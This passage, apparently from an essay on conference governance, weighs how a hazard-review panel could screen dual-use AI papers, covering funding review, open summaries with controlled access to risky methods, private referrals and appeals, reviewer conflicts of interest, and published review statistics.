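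The biggest gap in funding review is that companies pay for their own research. A university team building an attack agent might need a grant, but a company with its own computers would not. Funding review would also miss hazards that nobody foresaw when the project began. It could stop some of the worst university cases before they reach a conference, but the conference would still need its own screening for the rest.

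### Openness, false accusations and authority

Defenders of open publication argue that screening could suppress the warnings society most needs. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is such a warning, and AI companies use ABC-Bench to test models before release, so blocking either paper would have done harm.

Neither paper had to include dangerous details to be useful. Sharma and colleagues recommend the same division for biology, with open summaries and controlled access to high-risk methods. This approach answers the objection for papers that measure a danger. It is less convincing for a paper whose contribution is the dangerous method, since a summary would be of little use to other researchers. In those cases a conference would give up some openness, and it should acknowledge that.

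If people treated every referral as an accusation, false accusations would be common, because 12 of the 13 papers in the earlier example are harmless. The conference could keep referrals private and let a specialist dismiss the obvious mistakes before telling the authors anything. If a referral is not dismissed, the authors should be able to respond. The panel can give them its full reasons without creating a new risk, since they already know what is in the paper. NeurIPS denied an appeal to most authors whose papers it desk-rejected for AI use. A hazard panel should allow appeals, because its judgments would be much less certain than a detector score of 90%.

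The hardest objection to answer is that a small panel meeting in private would decide what others may publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the staff of the companies whose work they would judge. Staff from national safety institutes would reduce that conflict of interest but bring governments into the review. David Resnik, who studied journals' dual-use policies, is quoted in *One Study, Two Paths* as saying that many editors would dislike government involvement. Fixed terms and recusal rules help, and the panel could advise the program chairs, who would decide.

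Outsiders would still need a way to tell whether the panel was doing its job. Cranor and colleagues recommend that conferences publish the number of ethics reviews and their broad outcomes while keeping the details confidential, and that professional societies make this a condition of sponsorship. A hazard panel could publish the same information about its reviews without revealing anything dangerous.
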